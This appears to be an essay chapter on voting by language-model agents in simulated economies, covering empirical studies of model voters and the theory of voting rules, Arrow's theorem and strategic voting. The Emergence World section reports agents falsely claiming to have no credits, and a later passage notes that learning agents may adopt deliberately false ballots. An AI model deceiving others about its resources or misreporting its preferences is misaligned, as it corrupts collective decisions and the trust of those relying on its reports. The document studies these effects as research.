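A designer may not be able to predict an agent's votes from its answers to a values questionnaire. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), 66 models came out to the left of the Swiss parliament's average position on Smartvote, a political questionnaire. Nine models were then given the voters' booklets for 48 Swiss federal votes held between 2021 and 2026 and asked to vote. Their votes agreed most with the political centre, and a model's questionnaire position did not predict the direction of its votes (correlation −0.25, p = 0.55), though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate link. An agent that endorses equality in the abstract may not vote for a tax that brings it about, so the same agent could express different values in a vote on objectives than in a vote on policies.

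The ballot format matters too, although the most detailed evidence comes from models that are now old. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment in which 180 students chose among 24 city projects in Zurich, replacing the students with 180 voters run on GPT-4 Turbo and 180 run on LLaMA-2. Each group used four ballot formats: approving any number of projects, approving exactly five, ranking five, and distributing ten points. The project rankings from different formats had an average correlation of 0.81 for the students, 0.71 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.45 for LLaMA-2, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

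Reversing the order of the list changed LLaMA-2's collective ranking so much that its correlation with the original was −0.2. GPT-4's ranking changed less when the list was reversed, but reversing only the projects' identification numbers moved some of its lowest-ranked projects towards the top. Each agent still gave a convincing reason for its vote, so reading the explanations one at a time wouldn't have revealed the problem. The students never saw a reversed list, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better. A designer can partly address this by shuffling the options for every agent, which spreads the error evenly but doesn't make any single ballot more accurate.

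Language models may also tend to say yes. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) gave four models 47 parliamentary proposals and no persona beyond the instruction to be a helpful assistant. Two of the models voted for 43 proposals and one for 46, while the fourth voted for 39 and against only three. Yes-or-no votes on individual proposals can't distinguish support from a habit of agreeing.

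### Too little variety within groups

Minorities exist only if voters differ, and language-model voters differ less than people do. When Yang and colleagues let voters approve as many projects as they liked, the students approved anywhere from 2 to all 24, while GPT-4's approvals clustered around 5. Raising the model's temperature, which makes its output more random, produced more varied ballots but slightly less human-like results overall. Random variation is also a poor substitute for disagreement because it doesn't represent anyone's interests.

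Giving GPT-4 personas brought its votes closer to those of the students they described, but also exaggerated the students' preferences. The students gave only about half of their votes to their own district and favourite type of project, such as public transport, while the GPT-4 agents gave more. An electorate of such agents could make a society look more divided between groups, and more uniform within them, than it is.

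Such errors do particular harm when the persona is a demographic label. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. They argue that training text often records what outsiders say about a group rather than what its members say, and that training rewards the most likely answer, which removes differences between members. They found both problems in the models' answers, and changing the prompts and settings reduced the problems but did not remove them. If such models voted on a group's behalf, the group's dissenters would be the first to lose representation.

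In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash recommended a party to each respondent in a German election survey. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29 per cent of them. A model based on experts' ratings of the parties recommended the AfD to 20 per cent, and 15 per cent reported having voted for it. Some respondents may have been unwilling to admit an AfD vote, which would explain part of the gap between Gemini's recommendations and the reported votes. Gemini hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. If a designer had used the recommendations as ballots, the supporters of these two parties would have gone almost unrepresented.

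### A simulated referendum on bus fares

In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025), simulated residents voted on real policy questions, in a form close to a ballot on policies in an AI-run economy. Each of the 27 policies combined a bus fare ($0.75, $1.25 or $1.75), a sales tax (0.5, 1 or 1.5 per cent) and a fee per car trip (nothing, $0.50 or $1). One language-model agent voted on behalf of each of Chicago's 77 community areas. A conventional travel model supplied the travel times and costs under each policy, and the agents had to consider income, spending and access to daily destinations before voting.

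Yan and colleagues tried three voting rules with GPT-4o. Depending on the rule, agents ranked up to five policies, approved exactly five, or approved as many as they liked. For the ranked ballots, the researchers repeatedly eliminated the policy with the fewest first choices and transferred its votes until one policy had a majority. The same policy won under all three rules, with a 1 per cent tax, the lowest fare and a $0.50 driver fee. It won all ten repetitions with ranked ballots.

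That favourable result may be due to the electorate rather than the voting rules. Yan and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely the votes spread over the 27 policies, which has a maximum of 4.75 here. Each ballot listed five policies, so 77 identical ballots would score 2.32. The GPT-4o agents scored 2.74, barely more than the 2.61 for agents who all played an average Chicagoan, even though the share of households earning less than $25,000 ranges from 6 to 70 per cent across these communities. Voting rules give different results only when voters disagree, so an electorate this uniform is a weak test of them.

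The language model mattered more than the rule. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the spread rose to 4.02, and a policy with a 0.5 per cent tax won six of the ten repetitions. GPT-4o's explanations were upbeat in every community, while nearly a third of Claude's were neutral or negative. Yan and colleagues ask whether GPT-4o's training text contained too little about the hardship in some of these communities.

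The policy that the travel model found best for the worst-off traveller had the highest tax, the lowest fare and the highest driver fee, and it didn't reach the top five under any of the rules. GPT-4o agents for poorer communities were, if anything, less willing to accept a higher sales tax. They may have expressed a real dislike of taxes, or they may have mispredicted, since they saw times and costs but not the utilities that the travel model computed. Yan and colleagues write that local data strengthened the link between poverty and opposition to the tax, but in their regression estimates the interaction term cancels that link almost exactly.

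In Houston, GPT-4o agents chose the lowest tax and the highest driver fee in all ten repetitions, while the highest tax was optimal in the travel model under both the utilitarian and the egalitarian objective. The difference between the cities suggests that GPT-4o responds to local conditions, but the researchers did not compare the votes with actual residents' views. They also gave each community one agent with one vote, whatever its population, so a minority spread thinly over all 77 communities would have had no voter of its own.

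### Near-unanimity in Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) studies agents who live with the results of their votes for longer. The company Emergence AI ran five simulated towns, each with ten language-model agents, for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Every town had the same roles, rules and starting resources, and agents died if they ran out of energy. They could propose laws, which passed with 70 per cent approval. No principal optimised an objective, so the experiment is evidence about voters rather than about the whole system.

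Emergence AI's own post, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, matches the paper on the town run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not on all the other towns.

| Town | Share of votes in favour | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% (332 votes on 58 proposals) | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55–85% | 10 |
| Mixed | Near the 55% line in the paper, 55–85% in the post | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | "High" in the paper, 55–85% in the post | 0 |
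| GPT-5-mini | No votes | 0 |

The two accounts also disagree about which town had the highest participation. It was the mixed town according to the paper and the Claude town according to the post. Both describe one representative run of each town, and the numbers varied between runs.

Only about seven of the 332 votes in the Claude town were against, although the instructions had told the agents not to vote for everything and one of the ten had the role of provoking productive disagreement. Emergence AI calls this pattern a "rubber-stamp dynamic". The town was peaceful, with no recorded thefts, assaults or arson, but the votes don't necessarily show that everyone was content.

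Some opposition may have gone unrecorded. A proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its proposer supported it, and proposals received an average of 5.7 votes. This suggests that voting often closed before the remaining three of the ten agents had voted.

The agents' votes agreed more than their interests did. They competed for credits, which they needed to recharge their energy, and one of their first laws took credits from inactive agents. Akkil and colleagues checked messages against the credit ledger and confirmed 18 in which agents in the Claude town pleaded that they had no credits while holding some, more than in any other town. An agent can vote for a law that harms it because it mispredicts the law's effect or because its model tends to agree. If all ten agents did want the same laws, there was no minority on those questions for the voting rule to protect.

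Divided votes are no better evidence that minorities are protected. The mixed town had plenty of dissent, and seven of its ten agents died. Assessors have to measure what happened to the agents who lost votes, rather than rely on approval rates. The rules also allowed a large enough majority to remove an agent, and one agent, Mira, cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

The mixed town also suggests that adding voters changes how the existing ones behave. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions when they lived only with other Grok agents, but in only 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. This is at most a hint, because the comparison rests on one run of each town.

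### When one owner runs many agents

Ten agents on the same model can amount to something like one voter with ten ballots, even if nobody planned it. If each agent has one vote and agents are cheap to run, an owner can also gain influence deliberately by running more of them.

If A's owner registers two copies of A that vote but take no part in the economy, the egalitarian objective now beats the utilitarian one by four votes to three, and A's utility rises from 0.50 to 1.14. If the copies also work and receive the rebate, average skill falls and the egalitarian tax rate falls to 0.41. A and its copies then get 0.93 each, which gives an owner who collects from all three 2.80, while F's utility drops from 5.00 to 2.53.

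The copies can influence the policy even without a vote, so checking identities only when agents vote would miss this influence. Under the Nash objective, three agents like A enter the product three times, which makes the tax rate in the enlarged economy 0.245 instead of 0.219.

A voting rule is *false-name-proof* if no voter can gain by casting extra votes under other names. Vincent Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2008) identifies all such rules, including randomized ones, that also treat all options alike, ignore who cast which ballot, and never reward a voter for staying away. With some fixed probability, each of these rules picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and picks the one that every ballot ranks higher, or tosses a coin between them if the ballots disagree.

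The drawback is that the votes hardly affect the outcome. In the tax economy the agents disagree about every pair of objectives, so each objective wins with probability one third, as if nobody had voted. Even a majority of a million to one would end in a coin toss. A lone dissenter can therefore save an objective from certain defeat, even if the objection is frivolous.

Conitzer's result assumes that extra votes are free. Liad Wagman and Conitzer dropped that assumption in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (2008). For two options, they found a rule whose probability of choosing the majority's favourite approaches 1 as the electorate grows. The guarantee weakens considerably if groups can share the cost of extra votes. A designer could charge for registration, but a flat fee that F would hardly notice could keep A from voting.

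Verified identity avoids the coin toss by tying each vote to a person. *Personhood credentials* (Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes digital credentials that would let people show they are real without revealing who they are. Each issuer would give a person only one. Ordinary voting rules would then work again. But people can sell or lend a credential, and anyone who can't get one loses their vote, which is a serious risk for groups that already have trouble with official documents.

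The other remedy is to let people run as many agents as they like and weight the agents by the people they represent. A's owner would have one vote in total, so each of the owner's three agents would count for a third, and the utilitarian objective would again win three to two. The principal has to use the same weights in its formula, or the copies will still pull the policy in their owner's favour. In a simulation without real owners, the weights can come from population data. For Chicago, that would mean weighting each community's agent by its number of residents, which would remove the extra influence that small communities get from equal votes. It would still leave dissenters within each community unrepresented, because they have no agent of their own.

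## Choosing one objective from a list: voting rules, cycles and Arrow's theorem

Once the designer has settled who votes and with what weight, a voting rule has to turn the ballots into one objective. Suppose the five agents of the tax economy vote on the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian objectives, from here on U, N and E. Each agent predicts the results correctly, cares only about its own utility and reports its ranking honestly. The ballots are then:

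| Agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | E | N | U |
| C | N | U | E |
| D and F | U | N | E |

### The same ballots under four rules

*Plurality* counts only first choices. E and U get two votes each and N gets one, so a coin toss would decide between a tax of 43 per cent and no tax.

*Elimination*, which Yan and colleagues used for their ranked ballots on bus fares, first drops the objective with the fewest first choices. Here that is N, so C's vote goes to U, which wins by three votes to two.

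The *Borda count*, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, gives each option points according to its position on each ballot. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter on learning from preferences, defines the scores for three options as two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a last. N gets 6 points, U gets 5 and E gets 4.

*Pairwise majority* compares the objectives two at a time. N beats U with the votes of A, B and C, and beats E with the votes of C, D and F. U also beats E, by three votes to two. An option that beats every rival, as N does here, is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet.

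| Rule | Winner | A's utility | F's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | E or U, by coin toss | 1.14 or 0.50 | 2.61 or 5.00 |
| Elimination | U | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| Borda count | N | 0.99 | 3.73 |
| Pairwise majority | N | 0.99 | 3.73 |

Plurality and elimination discard N because only C ranks it first, although no agent ranks it last. A and B therefore lose a compromise they could accept. If C's second choice had been E, elimination would have chosen E, and D and F would have lost the compromise instead.

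The Borda count finds the compromise here, but its result depends on what else is on the list. Suppose the designer adds three custom objectives that lead to tax rates of 0.50 (the result of maximising the rebate), 0.55 and 0.60. All five agents rank E above each new objective, so none of the three can win. But with six options and points from 5 down to 0, E now wins with 19 points, ahead of N with 18 and U with 14. The new objectives add 15 points to E's score but only 12 to N's, because A prefers all three to N. A designer who wants the egalitarian objective could therefore get it by padding the list. Padding doesn't affect pairwise majority, since N still beats every other option.

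### Why the middle agent decides

N wins its pairwise contests because the three objectives differ, for the agents' purposes, only in the tax rate they lead to. The slope of an agent's utility with respect to the tax rate is

$$\frac{du}{dt} = (4-a) - (8-a)\,t.$$

For A, B and C, utility rises up to a favourite rate and then falls. For D and F, it falls from the start. Such preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that the options lie on a line and, on each side of a voter's favourite, the voter likes options less the further away they are.

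Duncan Black proved in 1948 that pairwise majority voting has a clear winner when preferences are single-peaked. Under his theorem, which Vlek presents in the lecture slides *Duncan Black*, a committee adopts the median motion. In order, the agents' five favourite tax rates are 0, 0, 0.20, 0.33 and 0.43, and the middle one is C's. C, D and F prefer 0.20 to any higher rate, while A, B and C prefer it to any lower rate. Each group is a majority, so no rate can beat 0.20, and the agents would settle on it if they voted directly on the tax. Given a list of three objectives, they settle on C's favourite, N.

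Economists applied this result to income taxes in the 1970s and early 1980s. Thomas Romer studied votes on a linear tax like the one here. Kevin Roberts showed that preferences needn't be single-peaked, as long as the order of agents from poorest to richest stays the same under every tax. Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard then used the idea to explain the size of government, arguing that redistribution grows when the average income rises relative to the median voter's income. The tax economy behaves in this way. If the mean of $a$ is $m$, an agent below the mean prefers the rate

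$$t = \frac{m-a}{2m-a}.$$

If F's value of $a$ doubles to 20 and nobody else's changes, the mean rises from 4 to 6, and C's favourite tax rises from 0.20 to 0.33.

The median result protects a minority less than the outcome for A and B suggests. A and B do fairly well because the agent in the middle happens to want some tax. If three of the five agents had the same skill, the median would always be one of those three, and the other two could not change the result. Majority voting also ignores how much anyone gains or loses. In a move from U to N, C gains 0.10 and F loses 1.27, but the vote would go the same way if F lost 3.

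With an even number of voters, there may be two agents in the middle, and majority votes can tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that adding a fixed ballot solves this, provided that the ballot is single-peaked on the same line. The principal's own ballot could serve this purpose, but using it carries the risks of giving the principal a vote at all.

### When majorities go in circles

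All this depends on the principal setting only one tax rate. In Zhang and colleagues' apple-picking game, the principal sets a separate rate for each of three income brackets, so a majority could ask it to tax the top, the middle or the bottom. Extra instruments help a principal pursue its objective more precisely, but they also make it easier for a majority to target a particular group.

In the extreme case, the principal can give any amount to anyone. Suppose three new agents, G, H and K, vote on how to share 12 units, and each cares only about its own share. The division $(7,5,0)$ gives G 7 units, H 5 and K nothing.

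| Contest | Winner | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|
| (7, 5, 0) against (0, 7, 5) | (0, 7, 5) | H and K |
| (0, 7, 5) against (5, 0, 7) | (5, 0, 7) | G and K |
| (5, 0, 7) against (7, 5, 0) | (7, 5, 0) | G and H |

The majority preference is cyclic, so none of the three divisions is a Condorcet winner. The equal split $(4,4,4)$ isn't one either, since it loses to each of them by two votes to one. In fact, no division is a Condorcet winner, because two agents can always vote to take everything from a third who has something and divide it between themselves. Sen's Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), uses the same kind of cake-division problem to show where majority rule becomes "thoroughly inconsistent".

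Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the outcome. Suppose the agents vote between two of the lopsided divisions, then between the winner and the third. If they vote honestly each time, the third division always wins. An agenda-setter who wants K to get nothing puts $(0,7,5)$ against $(5,0,7)$ first and saves $(7,5,0)$ for last.

Division problems are an especially bad case, but the trouble appears in most votes on policies that differ in several ways. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that if an unbeatable policy is one voter's favourite, the remaining voters must pair off so that the two members of each pair want to move it in exactly opposite directions. The median policy on a line meets this condition easily because there are only two directions, but with two or more tax rates to set, the condition would be met only by coincidence. In the late 1970s, Richard McKelvey showed that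 when it is not met, under broad conditions, a chain of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, including one that nearly everyone dislikes.

The limit $\delta$ on policy changes would restrict such a chain only if the starting policy stays fixed from round to round. Otherwise, the chain just takes more rounds.

Voting on weights between goals can also produce cycles once there are more than two goals. *Voting for Socially Responsible Corporate Policies* (Meirowitz, Pi and Ringgenberg, 2021) studies shareholders who all value profit and social goals but weight them differently. With two goals, more of one means less of the other, so shareholders are choosing a point on a single line of trade-offs. Majority voting is therefore stable when a firm pursues profit and one social goal, but generally unstable when it adds a second social goal. By the same reasoning, agents could vote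 on a weight between total and lowest utility with little risk of cycles, but adding a third goal, such as preserving the orchard, would bring the risk back.

Meirowitz and colleagues also examined who gets to make proposals. A chief executive with sole control of the agenda strongly influences policy, but this influence is limited because a proposal still has to beat the status quo. The designer who writes the list of objectives for an AI-run economy is in a similar position.

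Voting on standard welfare formulas protects agents from the worst of this. In the division problem, $(4,4,4)$ is the best division under both N and E, and all divisions are equally good under U because the total is always 12. None of the three formulas refers to particular agents, so no majority can use them to single out K. A custom objective such as "maximise the combined share of G and H" would remove that protection, so a designer should be wary of adding formulas that name groups.

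Impartial formulas can still produce a cycle among themselves. Suppose G, H and K live in an economy where the principal has three possible policies, with these utilities:

| | Policy chosen under U | Policy chosen under N | Policy chosen under E |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| H | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| K | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Sum | 15 | 12 | 11 |
| Product | 40 | 48 | 45 |
| Lowest | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each policy is the best one for its objective. But N beats U with the votes of G and H, E beats N with the votes of G and K, and U beats E with the votes of H and K. The other rules don't pick a winner either, since plurality gives each objective one vote and the Borda count gives each three points.

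With three options and no ties on the ballots, a designer can check whether preferences are single-peaked by looking for an option that is nobody's last choice. In the tax economy, N is such an option. In the table above, each objective is someone's last choice, so no arrangement of the three on a line would make the preferences single-peaked. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, makes this point about the standard example of a cycle, which has the same pattern.

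Requiring a larger majority can restore stability in some cases. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, give conditions under which no rival can beat the average voter's favourite if winning requires 64 per cent of the votes. Roughly, voters' preferences have to spread around a centre and not form separate camps, so a minority far from everyone else may break the condition. The rule wouldn't help K either, because two votes out of three, or 67 per cent, would still be enough to win.

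### Arrow's theorem

Replacing pairwise majority with another voting rule may not solve the problem, because the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every rule of a very general kind has some serious defect.

In Arrow's framework, a finite group of voters ranks a fixed set of alternatives, with ties allowed. A rule takes everyone's ranking and returns a collective preference over the alternatives. Arrow asked whether any rule could meet a few modest conditions, now usually stated as five.

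*Unrestricted domain* means that the rule gives a result for every combination of rankings. Three objectives allow 13 rankings, including those with ties, so five agents can submit 371,293 combinations. *Social ordering* means that the result is always a ranking from best to worst, which may contain ties but not cycles. *Weak Pareto* means that if every agent strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, the resulting ranking puts $x$ above $y$.

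*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* means that the collective ranking of $x$ and $y$ depends only on how each voter ranks those two. The Borda count fails this condition. Suppose D and F change their ballots from U, N, E to U, E, N. No agent has changed how it ranks N and U, but N drops from 6 points to 4 and falls behind U, which still has 5.

*Non-dictatorship* means that no voter's strict preferences always become the collective ones, whatever the others want. In the tax economy, pairwise majority ranks N above U and U above E, which is exactly C's ranking. But C is not a dictator, because it would lose if the other four agents all disagreed with it.

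Arrow's theorem shows that no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are three or more alternatives, although ordinary majority voting satisfies them all when there are only two.

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) gives a short proof that readers can follow without much mathematics. The proof assumes the other four conditions and shows that some voter must be a dictator.

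Suppose that every voter puts some alternative $b$ either at the very top or at the very bottom. Then the collective ranking must do so too. Otherwise, there would be alternatives $a$ and $c$ with $a$ at least as high as $b$, and $b$ at least as high as $c$. Now let every voter move $c$ above $a$ while leaving $b$ where it is. Nobody's comparison of $b$ with $a$ or $c$ has changed, so by independence the collective ranking still puts $a$ at least as high as $c$. But every voter now prefers $c$ to $a$, so weak Pareto requires the collective ranking to put $c$ above $a$, which is a contradiction.

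Next, $b$ starts at the bottom of every ballot, and the voters move it to the top one at a time. In the collective ranking, $b$ is at the bottom at the start and at the top at the end. By the first step of the proof, it can never be in between, so it must jump from bottom to top when one particular voter, $v$, moves it.

Now take two other alternatives, $a$ and $c$, and let $v$ rank $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$. The voters before $v$ keep $b$ at the top, those after $v$ keep it at the bottom, and all of them may rank $a$ and $c$ however they like. Every voter compares $a$ with $b$ as they did just before the jump, when $b$ was at the bottom of the collective ranking, so the collective ranking puts $a$ above $b$. Every voter compares $b$ with $c$ as they did just after the jump, when $b$ was at the top, so the collective ranking puts $b$ above $c$. Hence it puts $a$ above $c$, as $v$ does.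 By independence, the position of $b$ doesn't affect this result, so $v$ determines the collective ranking of $a$ and $c$ however the other voters rank them.

It remains to show that $v$ also decides between $a$ and $b$. Repeating the argument with $c$ in the role of $b$ shows that some voter dictates the ranking of $a$ and $b$. That voter must be $v$, because $v$ alone reversed the collective ranking of $a$ and $b$ at the jump, which would be impossible if someone else dictated it.

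The voting rule of Zhang and colleagues returns a single objective, while Arrow's conditions concern a full ranking, but similar impossibility results hold without a full ranking. Sen mentions a version that does not require consistency between choices, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is a similar result for rules that pick one winner and never reward a false ballot.

### What each way out gives up

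Arrow's theorem rules out only the combination of all five conditions. As Starr and Kravitz (2009), in *Salvaging Majority Rule*, point out in their lecture notes, dropping one condition is enough to make the others compatible. In the tax economy, the choices look like this:

| Condition given up | Rule that becomes possible | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-dictatorship | One agent decides | E if A decides, U if F does |
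| Weak Pareto | The designer fixes the ranking in advance | Whatever the designer wrote |
| Independence | Borda count | N, or E if the designer pads the list |
| Unrestricted domain | Pairwise majority on single-peaked preferences | N |
| Social ordering | Every agent has a veto | A three-way tie |

A designer who fixes the ranking in advance has built the kind of planner that Zheng and colleagues trained. The vote then serves no purpose, because the principal would not adopt another objective even if all the agents preferred it.

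Giving up independence is more attractive, and Arrow's arguments for the condition are not especially strong. One was that we can't observe what people think of options that aren't available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Gerry Mackie's objection that the condition also excludes information about options that are on the ballot. Whether D and F rank N just below U or at the bottom seems relevant to how bad N is for them. But the political scientist Iain McLean warned that rules without independence are easy to manipulate, and the padded list shows that the person who writes the ballot can manipulate them too, not only the voters.

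Relying on a restricted domain has the fewest drawbacks when agents' preferences actually satisfy the restriction. Designers of simulations have an advantage over designers of elections because they can often compute every agent's induced ranking and check for single peaks before choosing a rule. Knowing that agents are selfish isn't enough to rule out cycles, because G, H and K are all selfish and still produce one. Some evidence suggests that discussion before a vote brings people's preferences closer to single-peaked, even when they continue to disagree. Preferences that are single-peaked at first could stop being so if the designer later gives the principal a second tax to set, even if no agent changes its mind.

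Suppose we weaken the requirements on the collective ranking and allow $x$ to tie with $y$ and $y$ to tie with $z$ even though $x$ beats $z$. Allan Gibbard showed that the rules this allows are all oligarchies, in which a fixed group of voters gets its way when its members agree, and any member can stop the collective from ranking an option above one that the member prefers. If the group contains all five agents of the tax economy, every minority has a veto. But the agents disagree about every pair of objectives, so all three objectives tie. The principal needs one objective to maximise, so whoever breaks the tie makes the decision. If the group contains only D and F, it always chooses U.

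A designer could also accept cycles in the collective preference and stop after a fixed series of votes. Arrow later defended his demand for a ranking by arguing that the outcome should not depend on the path taken to it, and K's experience with agenda-setters suggests why a minority might agree.

Finally, agents could grade each objective as "good", "acceptable" or "poor" instead of ranking them, and the rule could choose the objective with the highest median grade. This rule satisfies all five conditions when they are restated for grades. It works only if voters mean roughly the same thing by their grades. If A gives a "good" to an outcome that F would call "poor", the grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

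### Can the principal simply read the agents' utilities?

Arrow excluded comparisons between people's utilities because he thought they had no meaning. Sen showed that the impossibility remains even if each person's utility is measured precisely, as long as each person has a separate scale that can't be compared with anyone else's. But if we can tell who is worse off than whom, even without knowing by how much, a rule that favours the worst-off person can satisfy Arrow's other conditions.

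This suggests that the principal might avoid the whole problem simply by reading agents' utilities instead of using their rankings. Real governments can't observe people's utilities directly, but a simulation stores each agent's utility as a number.

The numbers exist, but someone chose their scale. Multiply A's utility function by 10. A works exactly as much as before at every tax rate and ranks every pair of policies in the same way, so nothing in its behaviour could tell an observer which scale is right. But the policies change:

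| Objective | Tax rate on the original scale | Tax rate with A's utility multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| U | 0 | 0.33 |
| N | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| E | 0.43 | 0.33 |

Under U, A's gains now count ten times as much, so the principal introduces a substantial tax. Under E, B now has the lowest number instead of A, so the principal chooses B's favourite rate. Only N is unaffected. A developer might rescale an agent's reward to make training more stable without realising that this also changes how much the agent counts.

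Using the same utility formula for all five agents, and so making a coin worth as much to F as to A, was already a decision about welfare, even if it makes their numbers comparable.

Some research settles the scale by assumption. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a robot learns what several people want and tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. To make the sum meaningful, the paper assumes that each person's rewards for all the options add up to 1. Such an assumption changes the ranking of objectives in the tax economy. On the original scale, U had the highest total and E the lowest. If each agent's utilities under the three objectives are scaled to add up to 1, the totals are 1.76 for N, 1.64 for E and 1.60 for U. The new scale shrinks F's numbers the most, because F has the highest utilities, and so gives the poorer agents more influence. Adding a fourth objective would change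 everyone's scale again.

Sen answers that we often don't need an exact scale. We can conclude, without measuring utility precisely, that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. A designer can use the same idea to check how much a conclusion depends on the scale. Compared with the egalitarian tax, no tax raises the combined utility of C, D and F by 2.79 and lowers that of A and B by 0.95. No tax therefore has the higher total unless a unit of utility for A or B counts for more than about 2.9 units for the others. Someone can accept this conclusion without knowing the exact ratio if they think it is below 2, but not if they think it might be 5.

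Utility may also be the wrong thing to compare. Sen points out that people who have been deprived for a long time may learn to want little, so their satisfaction hides how badly off they are. The same could happen to simulated agents whose types change with experience. Sen would rather compare what people are able to do and be, while Rawls compared primary goods. In a simulation, the designer could have the principal compare coins, hours of work or access to the orchard. Amounts of apples or coins can be compared across agents, but treating them as measures of welfare is a further judgment.

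Even if utilities were perfectly comparable, the agents would still need to vote. The principal could calculate U, N and E, but the vote decides which of them to use. If the designer counts only the agents' rankings in that vote, Arrow's theorem still applies.

Rankings also leave out how well off each agent was to begin with, which matters to minorities. Two poor agents lose the vote between U and E by three to two, while the losers in the vote between N and U are the two agents with the most. Pairwise majority treats both defeats alike because it uses only the rankings.

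### Voting on the voting rule

It would seem fair to let the agents choose the voting rule too, since it affects the outcome so much. Suppose they vote on three rules: pairwise majority, which leads to N; elimination, which leads to U; and letting the poorest agent decide, which leads to E. Agents who care only about results rank these rules as they rank the objectives.

Someone now has to decide how to count the vote on rules. Pairwise majority wins under pairwise majority, elimination wins under elimination, and if the poorest agent, A, decides, A chooses the rule that lets A decide. Since each rule wins when it is used to count the vote, this second vote doesn't settle which rule to use, and a third would have the same problem.

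The designer can't avoid the problem by calling one of the rules neutral. Pairwise majority gives C's gain of 0.10 as much weight as F's loss of 1.27. The Borda count implicitly compares utilities by treating one step down the ballot as equally bad for everyone, although moving from U to N lowers D's utility by 0.10 and F's by 1.27. The Stanford chapter calls the choice of an aggregation method "itself a value judgment", and Arrow described his own conditions as value judgments too.

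Comparing utilities directly leads to a similar regress. Sen notes that if such comparisons are a matter of opinion, people will disagree about them, and combining their opinions is also a social choice problem. Imagining that agents choose a rule before they know their own skills does not help much either. Harsanyi's impartial observer would want a rule that leads to U, while Rawls's cautious chooser would want one that leads to E, so the same disagreement arises at an earlier stage.

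Some rules are still better than others despite the regress. Sen argues that the real question is how reasonable the conditions are, and some rules, such as dictatorship or a rule that can reject what everyone wants, fail conditions that hardly anyone would give up. A designer can discard those without a complete theory of welfare, then count the actual ballots under each remaining rule. If they all pick the same winner, as they did for the GPT-4o voters in Chicago, the choice among them doesn't matter. In the tax economy, the choice between elimination and pairwise majority nearly doubles A's utility and reduces F's by a quarter. A designer there should choose the rule before seeing the ballots and give the agents a reason for it that doesn't depend on who wins.

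## Setting a weight between objectives when voters can misreport

So far, the agents in the tax economy have voted honestly, but some would do better to lie. Under elimination, honest ballots lead to the utilitarian objective U and no tax, which leaves A with a utility of 0.50. If A instead ranks the Nash objective N above its real favourite, the egalitarian objective E, then E has the fewest first choices and drops out. B's vote passes to N, which wins by three votes to two, and A's utility rises to 0.99.

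Under the Borda count, N wins if everyone is honest, but F can gain by lying. If F falsely ranks N last, all three objectives tie at five points, and a draw with equal odds gives F 3.78 on average instead of 3.73. This is risky, because if D tries it too, E wins, which is the worst result for both.

Agents can find such lies without planning to deceive. If voting is one of the actions an agent learns by reinforcement, it will come to repeat false ballots that increase its reward. The principal may then succeed in optimising for preferences that no agent has.

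### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A voting rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Allan Gibbard (in 1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (in 1975) proved that a strategy-proof rule must be a dictatorship if it accepts every possible combination of rankings, picks one winner without using chance, and allows at least three options to win, depending on the ballots. In a dictatorship, the same voter always gets their favourite among the options that can win.

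A designer can avoid the theorem's result by dropping one of its assumptions. Majority voting is strategy-proof when there are only two options, but someone must first eliminate the others, which in the tax economy could include the compromise N. The designer could also use a rule that involves chance, or rely on agents' preferences having some structure, as they do when the options lie on a line.

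*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses a classical test for strategy-proofness that helps to explain why some rules pass. A voter's menu is the set of outcomes it could bring about by changing its own ballot while everyone else's ballots stay fixed. A rule is strategy-proof exactly when an honest ballot always gets each voter the best outcome on its menu. Under elimination, A's menu contains U and N, but its honest ballot gets it U, which is worse for A than N.

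### Selfishness as a vote in the apple-picking game

In the apple-picking game of Zhang and colleagues, the vote sets the weight on total output. Seven agents harvest an orchard that starts with 64 apples. A picked apple has a 2.5 per cent chance of growing back at each time step if four other apples are nearby, and no chance if none are. If agents pick every apple in an area, none will grow back there.

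The principal sees the whole orchard and every agent's running total. It sets a tax rate between 0 and 100 per cent for each of three brackets: the first 10 apples, the next 10, and everything above 20. Every 50 time steps it collects the tax and returns it in equal shares. The game starts without a tax, and the principal can change the rates by any amount. Several tax periods pass between votes.

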